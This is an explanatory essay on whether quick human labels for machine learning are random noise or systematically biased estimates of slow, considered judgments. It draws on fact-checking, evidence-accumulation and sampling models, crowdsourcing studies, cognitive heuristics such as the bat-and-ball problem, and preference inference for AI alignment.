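# Are quick human labels noisy or systematically biased estimates of considered judgments?

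## Quick labels, slow judgments, and two kinds of error

Machine learning systems often learn from labels, which are people's answers to questions such as whether an email is spam or which of two replies is better. The people who supply labels, called raters, usually answer in seconds or a few minutes because their time costs money. That is long enough for many questions, but on others the same person would answer differently after an afternoon of reading and thinking, and developers would rather have that considered answer. Whether quick answers can stand in for considered ones depends on the kind of errors they contain. Random errors tend to cancel out when a developer collects enough labels, but errors that all lean the same way remain.

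Mitt Romney, running for US president in 2012, told an interviewer that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but "actually cut it". A reader with thirty seconds to judge this might rely on a general impression of Romney and of Republican governors, who like to cut budgets, and put the chance that he was right at perhaps 60%. Given an hour, the same reader could look up the budgets. Jacobson (2012) did so for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, found that state spending rose from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002 to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007, a little under 5% a year, and rated the claim False.

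*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project web page from the research organisation Ought, opens with the same claim and says that one careful label can take up to five hours of deliberation and research. Professional fact-checkers can take longer. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia's Truth-O-Meter work?* estimates that a single claim takes hours, a few days or more, after which a panel of at least three editors at PolitiFact decides the rating. At five hours each, a million labels would take five million hours. It is therefore appealing to collect many quick labels and a few slow judgments, and train a model to predict the slow ones. The project's technical report, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), lists other judgments that would be useful to predict, including a doctor's advice after a thorough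 examination and a student's opinion of a video lecture after tracking down its sources.

Ought proposes to treat the quick judgments "as noisy labels", which implies that their errors are random rather than systematic. Evans and colleagues imply the same when they compare human thinking to an "anytime" algorithm, a procedure that has some answer ready whenever you stop it and a better one the longer it runs. Yet they also remark that hard questions can produce "random or systematically incorrect answers". Random and systematic errors are very different problems, and we need some notation to tell them apart.

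### Writing a judgment down

Evans and colleagues write a judgment as h(q,u,t), where q is the question, u is the person answering and t is the time they had. In their setting, h is the probability the person gives that a statement is true, and t is 0, 1 or 2 for quick, medium or slow. A quick label is h(q,u,0). A slow judgment, h(q,u,2), is what the same person, or a comparable one, would conclude after long thought, research or discussion.

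"Quick" here refers to the time a judgment takes and the rater's chance to look things up, not to the kind of thinking involved. Evans and colleagues say explicitly that a fast judgment can involve some rapid analytical reasoning.

The caution is needed because the distinction sounds like the one between System 1 and System 2, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, quote his definitions: System 1 "operates automatically and quickly, with little or no effort", while System 2 "allocates attention to the effortful mental activities that demand it". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts an objection by Keren and Schul, who pointed to experiments in which speed, effort and awareness do not always occur together, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.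 A thirty-second label may therefore involve System 2, and an hour's research may do little more than elaborate on a first impression.

### Bias and variance on one item

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates bias and noise with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, so anyone who has seen the first five can guess where a sixth would land. A noisy team's shots land all over the target.

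For labels, the bull's-eye is the slow judgment. Fix one question q. Let M be the average quick label on it, taken over raters and occasions, and let S be the average slow judgment. The item-level bias is the gap between them:

b(q) = M − S

Noise is the part of the error that varies at random between raters or occasions and averages to zero on the item. To see how the two combine, split a single rater's error into a distance from the crowd and a distance from the crowd to the target:

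h(q,u,0) − S = [h(q,u,0) − M] + [M − S]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared distance from the crowd, the squared bias, and a cross term, 2 × [h(q,u,0) − M] × [M − S]. Now average over raters. The distances from the crowd sum to zero, because M is the crowd's own average, and [M − S] is the same number for everyone, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

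Kahneman, in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, calls this equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias. (He writes the last term as noise squared, with noise as a standard deviation.)

Suppose four raters each spend thirty seconds on two political claims. Claim 1 sounds plausible but turns out to be wrong when researched, while Claim 2 sounds absurd but is mostly right. The numbers are invented probabilities that each claim is true.

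| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, quick label | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ben, quick label | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cleo, quick label | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Dev, quick label | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average quick label | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average slow judgment | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Item-level bias | +0.4 | −0.4 |

On Claim 1, the errors are 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.185, which is the sum of the squared bias (0.16) and the variance of the four labels (0.025). Most of the error is therefore bias, and a larger crowd of similar raters would reduce only the error from variance.

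In the last row of the table, the quick labels and the slow judgments both average 0.45 over the two claims. The crowd is off by 0.4 on each claim, but the biases have opposite signs and cancel in the average. A developer who compared only the overall averages would report no bias, which is why the definition applies to each item separately.

The target S is the group's average slow judgment, but a developer might prefer to compare each rater's quick judgment with that rater's own slow judgment, h(q,u,2). When the same people supply both judgments, the bias is the same under either target, because the average of the individual differences equals the difference of the averages. Only the variance changes, which now measures how much raters differ in the size and direction of their change of mind.

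### Three meanings of "systematic"

People who call quick labels systematically wrong can mean at least three things by it.

They may mean that raters share the error. All four raters put Claim 1 above its slow value of 0.2, so no weighting of their labels would bring the average down to 0.2 unless it gave some rater a negative weight. Item-level bias measures this shared error.

Or they may mean that the error is stable, so the same rater would make the same mistake if asked again next month. Ana's ratings are 0.2 above the crowd's on both claims. If this happens every time, her tendency to rate higher is systematic in this sense, though nobody else shares it.

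A third meaning is that features of the item predict the error. In the table, raters believe claims that sound plausible and doubt claims that sound absurd, so someone who knew only how a claim sounded could guess the direction of the crowd's error. This might happen in real fact-checking too. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers and volunteers often relied on general understanding where a professional would verify each detail. Common sense is enough to judge a claim that a shark was swimming on a Houston freeway, but it helps much less when a claim depends on a particular year or on how someone counted purchases. The volunteers were also poor at judging which claims were difficult.

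An error can have one of these properties without the others. Raters may share a large error on each of a thousand items with no visible feature that predicts its direction. An error may be predictable and still average to zero over the whole dataset, as in the table. Changes between occasions can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, and the new labels followed much the same sequence of functions, shifted by one step. A study of one reader and three myths provides only a hint, but variation between occasions is not necessarily random.

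Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build a similar separation into a statistical model. They write the error of annotator i on item j at trial t as

ε(i,j,t) = β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

Here β belongs to the item, ρ to the person and σ to the occasion. In the examples, annotators fact-check claims. ρ is illustrated by an annotator without medical knowledge who twice rejects the true statement that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, while a colleague accepts it both times. σ is illustrated by an annotator who accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it on a second pass, perhaps because they were tired. The model measures error against a true label, but the same breakdown works if a slow judgment replaces that label.

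### One rater's bias is a crowd's noise

Ana's lean seems to be both a bias and not a bias, and the vocabulary of *Noise* helps here. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the total unwanted variation among people judging the same cases system noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise how the book divides it:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

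Level noise comes from consistent differences between judges, such as one doctor who always draws larger tumour outlines than another. Pattern noise comes from differences in how judges respond to particular cases. Occasion noise, which the book counts as part of pattern noise, comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure.

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) arranges labels in a grid with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and defines level noise as the standard deviation of the row averages. In the table above, Ana's row average is 0.65, Ben's is 0.25, and Cleo's and Dev's are both 0.45. The variance of those four averages is 0.02. Cleo and Dev have the same average, but Cleo is 0.1 above the crowd on Claim 1 and 0.1 below it on Claim 2, while Dev is the reverse. These differences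 add a pattern variance of 0.005, which brings the total to the 0.025 found earlier. A single round of labels can't show whether Cleo's pattern is a lasting quirk or a passing mood, so someone would have to ask her again to find out.

Now suppose a developer hires only Ana and uses the average slow judgments as the target. Her errors across the two claims average +0.2, and asking her the same questions fifty times won't remove that bias. If the developer hires all four raters, Ben's opposite lean cancels hers, and her habit shows up only as variance. So whether a stable personal habit counts as bias or noise depends on whether the labels come from one person or a group. It also depends on the target. If Ana is just as generous after a day's research, her generosity isn't an error when measured against her own slow judgment.

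A psychological bias can likewise contribute to either term of the equation. Kahneman told Nesterak that the word "bias" names both an average error and a mechanism in the mind that produces errors. Wahid and colleagues conclude that the mechanism adds to statistical bias if most people share it, and to noise if it works differently in different people. Wide scatter among raters therefore does not show that each of them was answering at random.

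Scatter is easy to measure because a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases independently, needs no correct answer. In Kahneman's example, executives at an insurance company expected underwriters' figures for the same case to vary by about 10%, but the variation was closer to 55%. Kejriwal and colleagues ran such an audit on test questions for AI systems and found appreciable noise even under careful laboratory conditions. On a crowdsourced set, the noise was enough to move estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. But a noise audit can't detect an error that everyone shares, so finding item-level bias requires slow judgments too.

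### The slow judgment is not the truth

A slow judgment isn't guaranteed to be right either. Jacobson's verdict on Romney depended on whether to adjust spending for inflation. In plain dollars, spending rose by about 24% over the five years, but after adjusting for inflation it fell by about 0.3%. Jacobson used plain dollars because Romney had said without qualification that he cut spending. That is a reasonable reading, but another careful person might have preferred the adjusted figure. Nine months earlier, in *Mitt Romney said as governor he built a Massachusetts rainy day fund*, Rogers (2011) had given a Mostly True rating to a speech containing a similar boast. The two ratings don't directly conflict, since the earlier one rested mainly on the state's reserve fund, but they show how much a slow verdict depends on what the fact-checker takes the claim to be.

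A quick label therefore has two biases, one relative to the slow judgment and one relative to the truth, and they differ by the slow judgment's own bias. If raters put a claim at 0.6, the slow average is 0.2 and the claim is in fact true, then the quick labels are 0.4 too high as predictions of the slow judgment and 0.4 too low as estimates of the truth. The distinction matters when reading experiments because many score answers against a known fact or a mathematical rule. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* scored them against the answer that probability theory prescribes. Its more reflective participants slightly but consistently underweighted base rates (how common something is to begin with). Less reflective participants made bigger errors, but these scattered in both directions, so their mean error was smaller. Because the study compared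 different people and measured error against probability theory, it doesn't directly show how one person's answer changes with time, but it does weaken the assumption that more reflection always means less bias.

When predicting slow judgments, the target remains h(q,u,2), even if that judgment is wrong. There are three main views of how h(q,u,0) differs from it. On the noise view, a quick label is the slow judgment plus random scatter, so b(q) is close to zero on nearly every item. On the heuristic-bias view, a hurried rater uses a heuristic, a mental shortcut that draws on only part of the relevant information, so b(q) is large wherever the shortcut and the full evidence point in different directions. On the third view, the mind processes evidence noisily, and turning that noisy evidence into an answer shifts the average quick label in a predictable direction.

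## The view that quick labels are noisy estimates

On the noise view, extra time makes an answer more precise but doesn't shift it in any consistent direction. Evans and colleagues express this view when they write that quick judgments "are well-typed and provide increasingly good approximations to slow judgments over time". "Well-typed" is a programming term, and here it means that the quick answer has the same form as the slow one. If both are probabilities between 0 and 1, a developer can compare them, average them or train on them without converting either.

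Evans's slides on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, illustrate the idea with a rater called Alice. She puts Romney's claim at 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine minutes, and 0% after long research. Her estimates don't fall steadily, but they never go above 50%. A second rater, Bob, starts at 55% and settles at 70%, so even in this illustration more time doesn't help everyone.

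Evans and colleagues concede that some problems don't work like this. Halfway through a long calculation, a person may have no idea of the answer. But they think that on many real-world problems a first guess is somewhat accurate and gradually improves. If so, quick labels provide useful information at low cost, and on a fixed budget a model may learn more from a mix of quick and slow labels than from slow labels alone. Sites such as YouTube and Reddit already hold vast numbers of quick labels in the form of clicks, likes and short comments.

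As an alternative to treating quick judgments as noisy labels, Ought suggests using them as a regularizer, an extra constraint that stops a model from fitting its few slow labels too closely. This use relies less on the noise view, but neither use requires quick labels to contain only noise. Evans calls them "noisy/biased labels". He also warns that a system which optimises easily obtained signals, such as quick judgments or advertising revenue, may at first do well by slow judgment but "will ultimately diverge" from it.

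### A belief that drifts towards the answer

Psychologists often describe a choice between two answers with an evidence accumulation model, in which a person's belief is a running total, X. It starts at zero, with no lean either way, then rises with evidence for one answer and falls with evidence for the other. Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024), in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, write its movement as

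dX = μ dt + √(2D) dW

The drift μ is the strength of the evidence, and its sign gives the correct answer. For labels, we can take that sign to represent the slow answer, which a person would reach if they never had to stop. dW is a random jolt, and the diffusion coefficient D sets its size. X is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's.

A rater with a deadline can't wait for the accumulated evidence, X, to grow large. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, call this the interrogation paradigm, because the rater has to answer at a set moment. In the version that *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) describes, the rater then compares X with a single threshold. For an unbiased rater that threshold is zero, so they say yes if X is positive and no if it is negative.

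By time t the drift has contributed μt, and the jolts have built up a variance of 2Dt, so X follows a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The chance that it lies on the correct side of zero is

P(correct) = Φ(μt / √(2Dt))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The signal grows in proportion to t but the noise only in proportion to its square root, so the answer becomes more reliable with time. With μ = D = 1:

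| Deadline t | Chance of giving the slow answer | Probability the median rater assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 84% | 88% |

A rater who stops at t = 0.1 does only a little better than chance. But as long as the evidence favors one answer, raters do better than chance however short the deadline.

Majority voting can make these quick labels more reliable. In this model, if the jolts are independent across raters, a majority of 11 raters at t = 0.1 gives the slow answer about 73% of the time, a majority of 31 about 84%, and a majority of 101 about 96%. So 31 quick votes are about as reliable as one vote from a person who thinks for twenty times as long. If the raters reported their running totals instead of votes, twenty raters would be enough, because their totals would add up to a normal variable with mean 2 and variance 4, which is exactly the distribution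 of one person's total at t = 2.

The model still leaves some item-level bias. At t = 0.1 the median rater assigns the slow answer a probability of 52%, while the slow judgment will be close to 100%. The average quick label is therefore biased towards 50% on every item. This does limited harm, because the average never crosses 50% and a majority still finds the slow answer.

The shortfall also disappears if we group items by their quick answer. Of all the claims to which an ideal reasoner assigns 60% after a few seconds, 60% will turn out to be true, so the slow judgments on them will also average 60%. A model that learns from such quick probabilities should make the same predictions as one that learns from slow ones, provided that raters are equally well calibrated on every kind of item the model can tell apart. The raters in the earlier table of invented labels don't meet this condition,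 because they overrate whatever sounds plausible.

The arithmetic also requires everyone to start at zero, with no initial lean. Linn and colleagues mainly study people who do start with a lean, and they find that the earliest answers in a large group then follow the strongest initial leans.

Another worry is the timescale. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard model as one in which evidence arrives at a constant rate over the second or two that a decision takes. An hour's research into the Massachusetts budget differs in more than length, because its evidence arrives unevenly, and one table of spending figures can settle a question that fifty minutes of reflection couldn't.

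### Quick answers as samples

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, reach a similar view by trying to explain why the average of many people's guesses often matches what ideal probabilistic reasoning would give, even though individual guesses vary widely. They propose that a person's knowledge amounts to a distribution of possible answers, and that a quick guess is one or a few draws from it.

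One of their examples comes from Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who asked people to predict the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the ideal prediction, and across this and similar questions the spread of guesses closely matched an ideal reasoner's uncertainty. If each person had worked out the best guess and then made a small error, the guesses would have clustered around it. Other experiments asked the same person for several guesses and found that the errors in those guesses were independent, as one would expect of separate draws.

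Suppose a person answering a yes-or-no question would, given everything they know, assign one answer a probability p above one half. They draw k samples and go with the majority. Let q be the chance that they choose the more probable answer. If p is 0.7, then q is 70% with one sample, 78% with three and 92% with eleven. For labels, we want to measure q, because it is the chance of agreeing with the answer the same person would give after drawing samples forever. The chance of being right about the world is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). In this example, that is 58% with one sample and never exceeds 70%, because the more probable answer is wrong 30% of the time.

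Vul and colleagues argue that it can be sensible to stop after very few samples, since each one takes time that could go to the next decision. If a mistake loses as much reward as a correct answer gains, and acting on a decision takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample, then one sample per decision brings in the most reward over time. A rater paid a fixed sum per label faces a similar trade-off. People also seem to sample more when more is at stake. Across 25 studies in which participants repeatedly predicted an outcome, the size of the stakes correlated at 0.61 with the estimated number of samples participants used. The studies differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

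A crowd of raters who each draw one sample can reproduce one person's patient reflection, but not research. If they all draw independently from the same distribution, the share who say yes approaches the probability that a fully reflective person would assign, and the majority picks the answer that person would favour. But more samples only draw on what people already believe. A reader whose general impression gives Romney's claim a 60% chance of being true will settle more firmly on "true" as they draw more samples, although an hour studying the state budgets would lead them to conclude that it is false.

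### Cheap labels against expert labels

Crowdsourcing gave the noise view its practical appeal. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave five language tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and collected ten independent labels per item. They described such labels as "more plentiful but noisier than expert data" and tested how many were needed per item to match an expert. The table shows the results of averaging ten workers' ratings or taking their majority vote.

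| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 0.69 correlation with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 0.952 correlation with published ratings | 0.958 in an earlier replication |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% agreement with expert labels | 91% to 96% between experts |
| Say which of two events came first | 94% agreement | No expert figure for this version |
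| Pick the sense of the word "president" | 99.4% agreement | 98% for the best automatic system |

On the headlines, it took four workers on average to match one expert. Anger needed only two and surprise needed nine, while for fear even ten fell slightly short. On "president", the combined vote disagreed with the expert label only once, when nine of the ten workers voted against a label that turned out to be a mistake. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

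Snow and colleagues then trained a simple program to rate headlines. For five of the seven ratings, the program did better when trained on one worker's label per headline than on one expert's labels. They suggest that each expert has a strong personal bias, whereas a set of labels from several workers mixes many biases. Ana's generosity became noise in the same way once Ben joined her.

This is good evidence that cheap labels can replace expert ones on such tasks, but weaker evidence that quick labels can replace slow ones, because the experts were different people, not the same workers with more time. Snow and colleagues had also picked tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. Most readers know which kind of president a sentence is about as soon as they finish reading it, and more thought would change very little. In the accumulation model, these items have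 a large drift, so plenty of evidence accumulates even before a short deadline. For the headline ratings, correlation also ignores any error that shifts every score equally. If all the workers had rated every headline 20 points too angry, the correlations would have been just as high.

### The same assumption for preferences

Many labels are choices between two options, such as two drafts of a reply, with no fact to check them against. A common way to describe these is the Boltzmann model. It gives each option a value r and says that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher one:

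P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The parameter β measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either option, and at a very high β the rater almost never picks the worse one.

Treating quick preferences as noisy versions of slow ones means assuming that more time changes only β, not r. Suppose that A is better than B by one unit. A hurried rater with β = 0.36 prefers A 59% of the time, and a patient rater with β = 1.66 prefers it 84% of the time, the same figures as for deadlines of 0.1 and 2 above. However low β falls, the worse option never becomes the more popular one. With enough hurried comparisons, a developer can therefore infer the differences in r from the percentages, up to a choice of scale.

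The Boltzmann model also follows from the accounts of thinking above. If a rater has no deadline and stops when X reaches a threshold at θ or −θ, Linn and colleagues give the chance of a correct choice as 1/(1 + exp(−μθ/D)). If the drift μ is the difference in value between the options, this is the Boltzmann model with β = θ/D, so β rises with a more cautious threshold (higher θ) and falls with noisier thinking (higher D). Sampling leads to the same curve. In one strategy that Vul and colleagues analyse, a person draws samples until one option is ahead by T. The log odds of choosing an option are then T times the log odds that a single sample favours it.

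Neither version allows for a change in r itself. A rater might prefer the more fluent of two replies at a glance, then check it and find that it is wrong. In that case, more hurried comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the hurried values, which aren't the ones the developer wanted.

### What the noise view predicts

Paired labels, which are quick and slow judgments of the same items, can test the noise view. If the view is right, wrong answers should be scattered, and on average at least half of quick raters should agree with the slow answer on any item. If ten people answer independently, the chance that nine or more disagree with the slow answer should therefore be at most about 1%, even on the hardest questions. A dataset with many such lopsided items would be hard to reconcile with the view.

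Raters should also have low confidence when they are wrong. In the accumulation model with μ = D = 1, a rater at t = 0.1 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of assigning 90% or more probability to the wrong answer. At t = 0.5 the chance is still only about 1 in 300. Raters who are often both quick and confident, yet change their minds after research, don't fit this view.

On this view, labels should also not move in a common direction when people get more time, beyond spreading out from 50%. Answers that start at 60% should still average 60% after research, with some rising towards certainty and others falling sharply. An observer should not be able to use visible features of the item, such as plausible wording or the speaker's party, to predict which way those answers will move.

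Finally, larger crowds should keep getting closer to the slow answer. In the example above, the majority's error rate falls from 27% with 11 raters to 4% with 101, and it approaches zero as more join. If real crowds stop improving well before that, the remaining error is one their members share.

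## The view that quick labels are systematically biased

On the heuristic-bias view, hurried raters share errors because they take the same mental shortcuts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began this research in the early 1970s, described several shortcuts for judging probabilities and quantities in a 1974 paper. People using the availability shortcut judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People using representativeness judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. Both shortcuts often work; common things, for example, are usually easier to recall. But when a shortcut fails, the people who use it tend to err in the same direction.

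### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) explained such shortcuts by a single mechanism, attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one instead. The reader who gave Romney's claim a 60% chance after thirty seconds didn't know what had happened to the budget. She judged whether cutting spending sounds like something a Republican governor would do, and turned that impression into a probability. She could have checked her answer, but in his Nobel lecture Kahneman repeats his and Frederick's suggestion that such monitoring is "normally quite lax".

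We can write this in the notation used earlier. Let A(q) be the value of the substitute attribute on question q, here how typical the claim sounds, and let g be the rule that turns that impression into an answer. Then

h(q,u,0) = g(A(q)) + ε

where ε is noise that averages to zero on the item. Averaging over raters removes ε, which leaves an item-level bias of

b(q) = g(A(q)) − S(q)

where S(q) is the average slow judgment on q. The bias is small wherever the impression and the research lead to the same answer, and largest where they come apart.

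Even a good shortcut leaves some bias. Suppose that, across a dataset, A and S both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at 0.9. The best estimate of S from A alone is 0.9 × A. Its biases average zero over the dataset, but on a typical item the bias is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44 standard deviations.

### Ten cents

In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked how much the ball costs, many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

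Kahneman and Frederick, quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, explain that $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and that 10 cents is about the right size for an answer. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, writes the shortcut as an equation. One of its problems describes a park with 140 adults and children, in which there are 100 more adults than children. If x is the number of children, the right equation is 100 + 2x = 140, which gives 20, but the tempting one is 100 + x = 140, which gives 40. For a total T and a difference D, the right answer is (T − D)/2 and the shortcut gives T − D. The shortcut's answer is always double the right one, so anyone who knows T and D can predict the likely mistake before anyone answers.

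A small change to the problem makes the same subtraction correct. In a version from *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, a magazine and a banana together cost 290 cents and the magazine costs 200 cents, so the banana costs 90 cents.

Nearly all wrong answers to the original problem are 10 cents. *Upon Repeated Reflection* reports that 43.5% of its participants on Mechanical Turk gave the correct answer of 5 cents, 53.2% answered 10 cents, and 3.3% gave some other answer, so about 94% of the wrong answers were 10 cents. In *Slower is not always better*, 259 of the 274 wrong answers, or about 95%, were 10 cents.

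The average of the 5-cent and 10-cent answers on Mechanical Turk is about 7.75 cents, a price that hardly anyone gave. If the errors were noise around the right answer of 5 cents, answers of 4 or 6 cents would be more common than 10, and the errors below 5 would balance the errors above it. Under the unbiased accumulation model in the previous section, a wrong answer also could not be the most popular one, however short the deadline.

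Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made a short test from this problem and two others. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The right answer is 5 minutes, but the tempting one is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The right answer is 47 days, but the tempting one is 24. The tempting answer is far too high for the widgets and far too low for the lily pads, and in both cases a reader could predict the direction of the error from the wording. Of Frederick's 3,428 respondents, mostly university students, 33% missed all three problems and 17% solved them all.

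People who gave the wrong answer, 10 cents, estimated that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who correctly answered 5 cents estimated 62%. This suggests that the first group didn't think they were guessing, although it isn't a direct measure of confidence. Frederick also found scribbles in which someone had crossed out 10 cents and written 5, but never the reverse.

He contrasts the bat and ball with a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, where the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The same shortcut gives 24 cents for the bagel instead of 12, yet people solve this problem far more often, probably because 37 is harder to split into 13 and 24 than 110 is to split into 100 and 10. So the equation predicts which mistake people will make, but how many make it depends on how easily the shortcut comes to mind.

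It is less clear that the answer of 10 cents comes from intuition alone. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* summarises 59 studies that Meyer and Frederick published in 2023. They found that most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and that people often know how they got there. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) associates precise, repeatable answers with analytical thinking and noisy ones with intuition. By that standard, the pattern of errors also suggests analytical thinking, with people correctly carrying out the wrong calculation. Whether the error comes from intuition or analysis, the result for a developer is the same, because many raters share it.

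These studies measure error against the correct arithmetic answer, not against what the same person would say after long thought. The two should usually agree, since the right answer is easy to check, but Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes two of Meyer and Frederick's results that raise doubts. When people were asked to consider whether the answer to a version priced in dollars could be $5, most still answered $10. In another version, people were told that the answer was $5 and asked to enter it, and 23% got it wrong. The post notes that participants had no money at stake, so some may have been careless or joking. But for anyone who would answer $10 even after an hour's thought, the quick label matches the considered judgment, although both are wrong.

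### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, published in 1983, describes a woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 90% of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is both is 4.5%.

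Here the substitute attribute is resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the description fit her better, even though it also makes the description less probable. With only two possible answers, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so their agreement isn't evidence of bias. But the fact that most people are wrong does suggest bias, because if people were estimating the probabilities and making random errors, fewer than half should choose the wrong answer.

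### When mistakes hide what people want

The same issue arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's values from their choices. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thinks that even with these resources, the problem of finding a reasonable approximation of what that person wants "remains wide open".

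The table predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but a system that copies it will repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, the system needs information about which choices are mistakes, and more accurate prediction doesn't provide it. In the Boltzmann model from the previous section, for example, reversing the sign of both the reliability parameter β and every option's value r leaves each choice probability unchanged. The model therefore predicts the same choices for someone who usually picks what they like and for someone with opposite tastes who usually picks what they dislike. Developers rule out the second possibility by assuming that β is positive, which is a sensible assumption about human error but one they had to make before looking at the data.

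Christiano concludes that humans "are not rational agents with some noise on top", and that the model of their errors is "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving between two places, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Predicting slow judgments is easier in one respect, because a developer who collects some of them can see which answers raters revise and learn from those examples of mistakes.

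Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show how a different error model can reverse a conclusion. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, a system that treats all errors as noise would infer that they value smoking. Their alternative allows for temptation through hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its face value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person would rather have $100 now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $110 is worth about $3.44 and the $100 about $3.23, so the same person now prefers to wait for the $110, but will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

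In one example, a simulated agent eats out three times. It goes to a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoids passing a donut store. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as random error. A model that includes temptation can explain the detour and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. When Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% also inferred a preference for the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is barely distinguishable from an even split, so it offers little evidence that people generally reason this way. Still, the example shows that the more frequent choice needn't be the preferred one.

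People may also make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for several methods in some settings and shows that no such guarantee is possible in others.

### The "bias bias"

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that researchers tend to see systematic error where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all. He calls this tendency the "bias bias."

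He argues that researchers sometimes score a sensible answer against the wrong standard. For example, someone who flips a coin four times is more likely to see two heads followed by a tail than three heads in a row, because four of the 16 possible sequences contain the first string and only three contain the second. Most people choose the first string, but psychologists called this a fallacy because the two strings are equally likely in any three flips. Similarly, patients agree to surgery more readily when a doctor says that 90% are alive after five years than when the doctor says that 10% are dead. The two statements are logically equivalent, but experiments found that speakers tend to choose the positive wording when fewer patients would survive without surgery. The wording therefore carries information that a patient can reasonably use.

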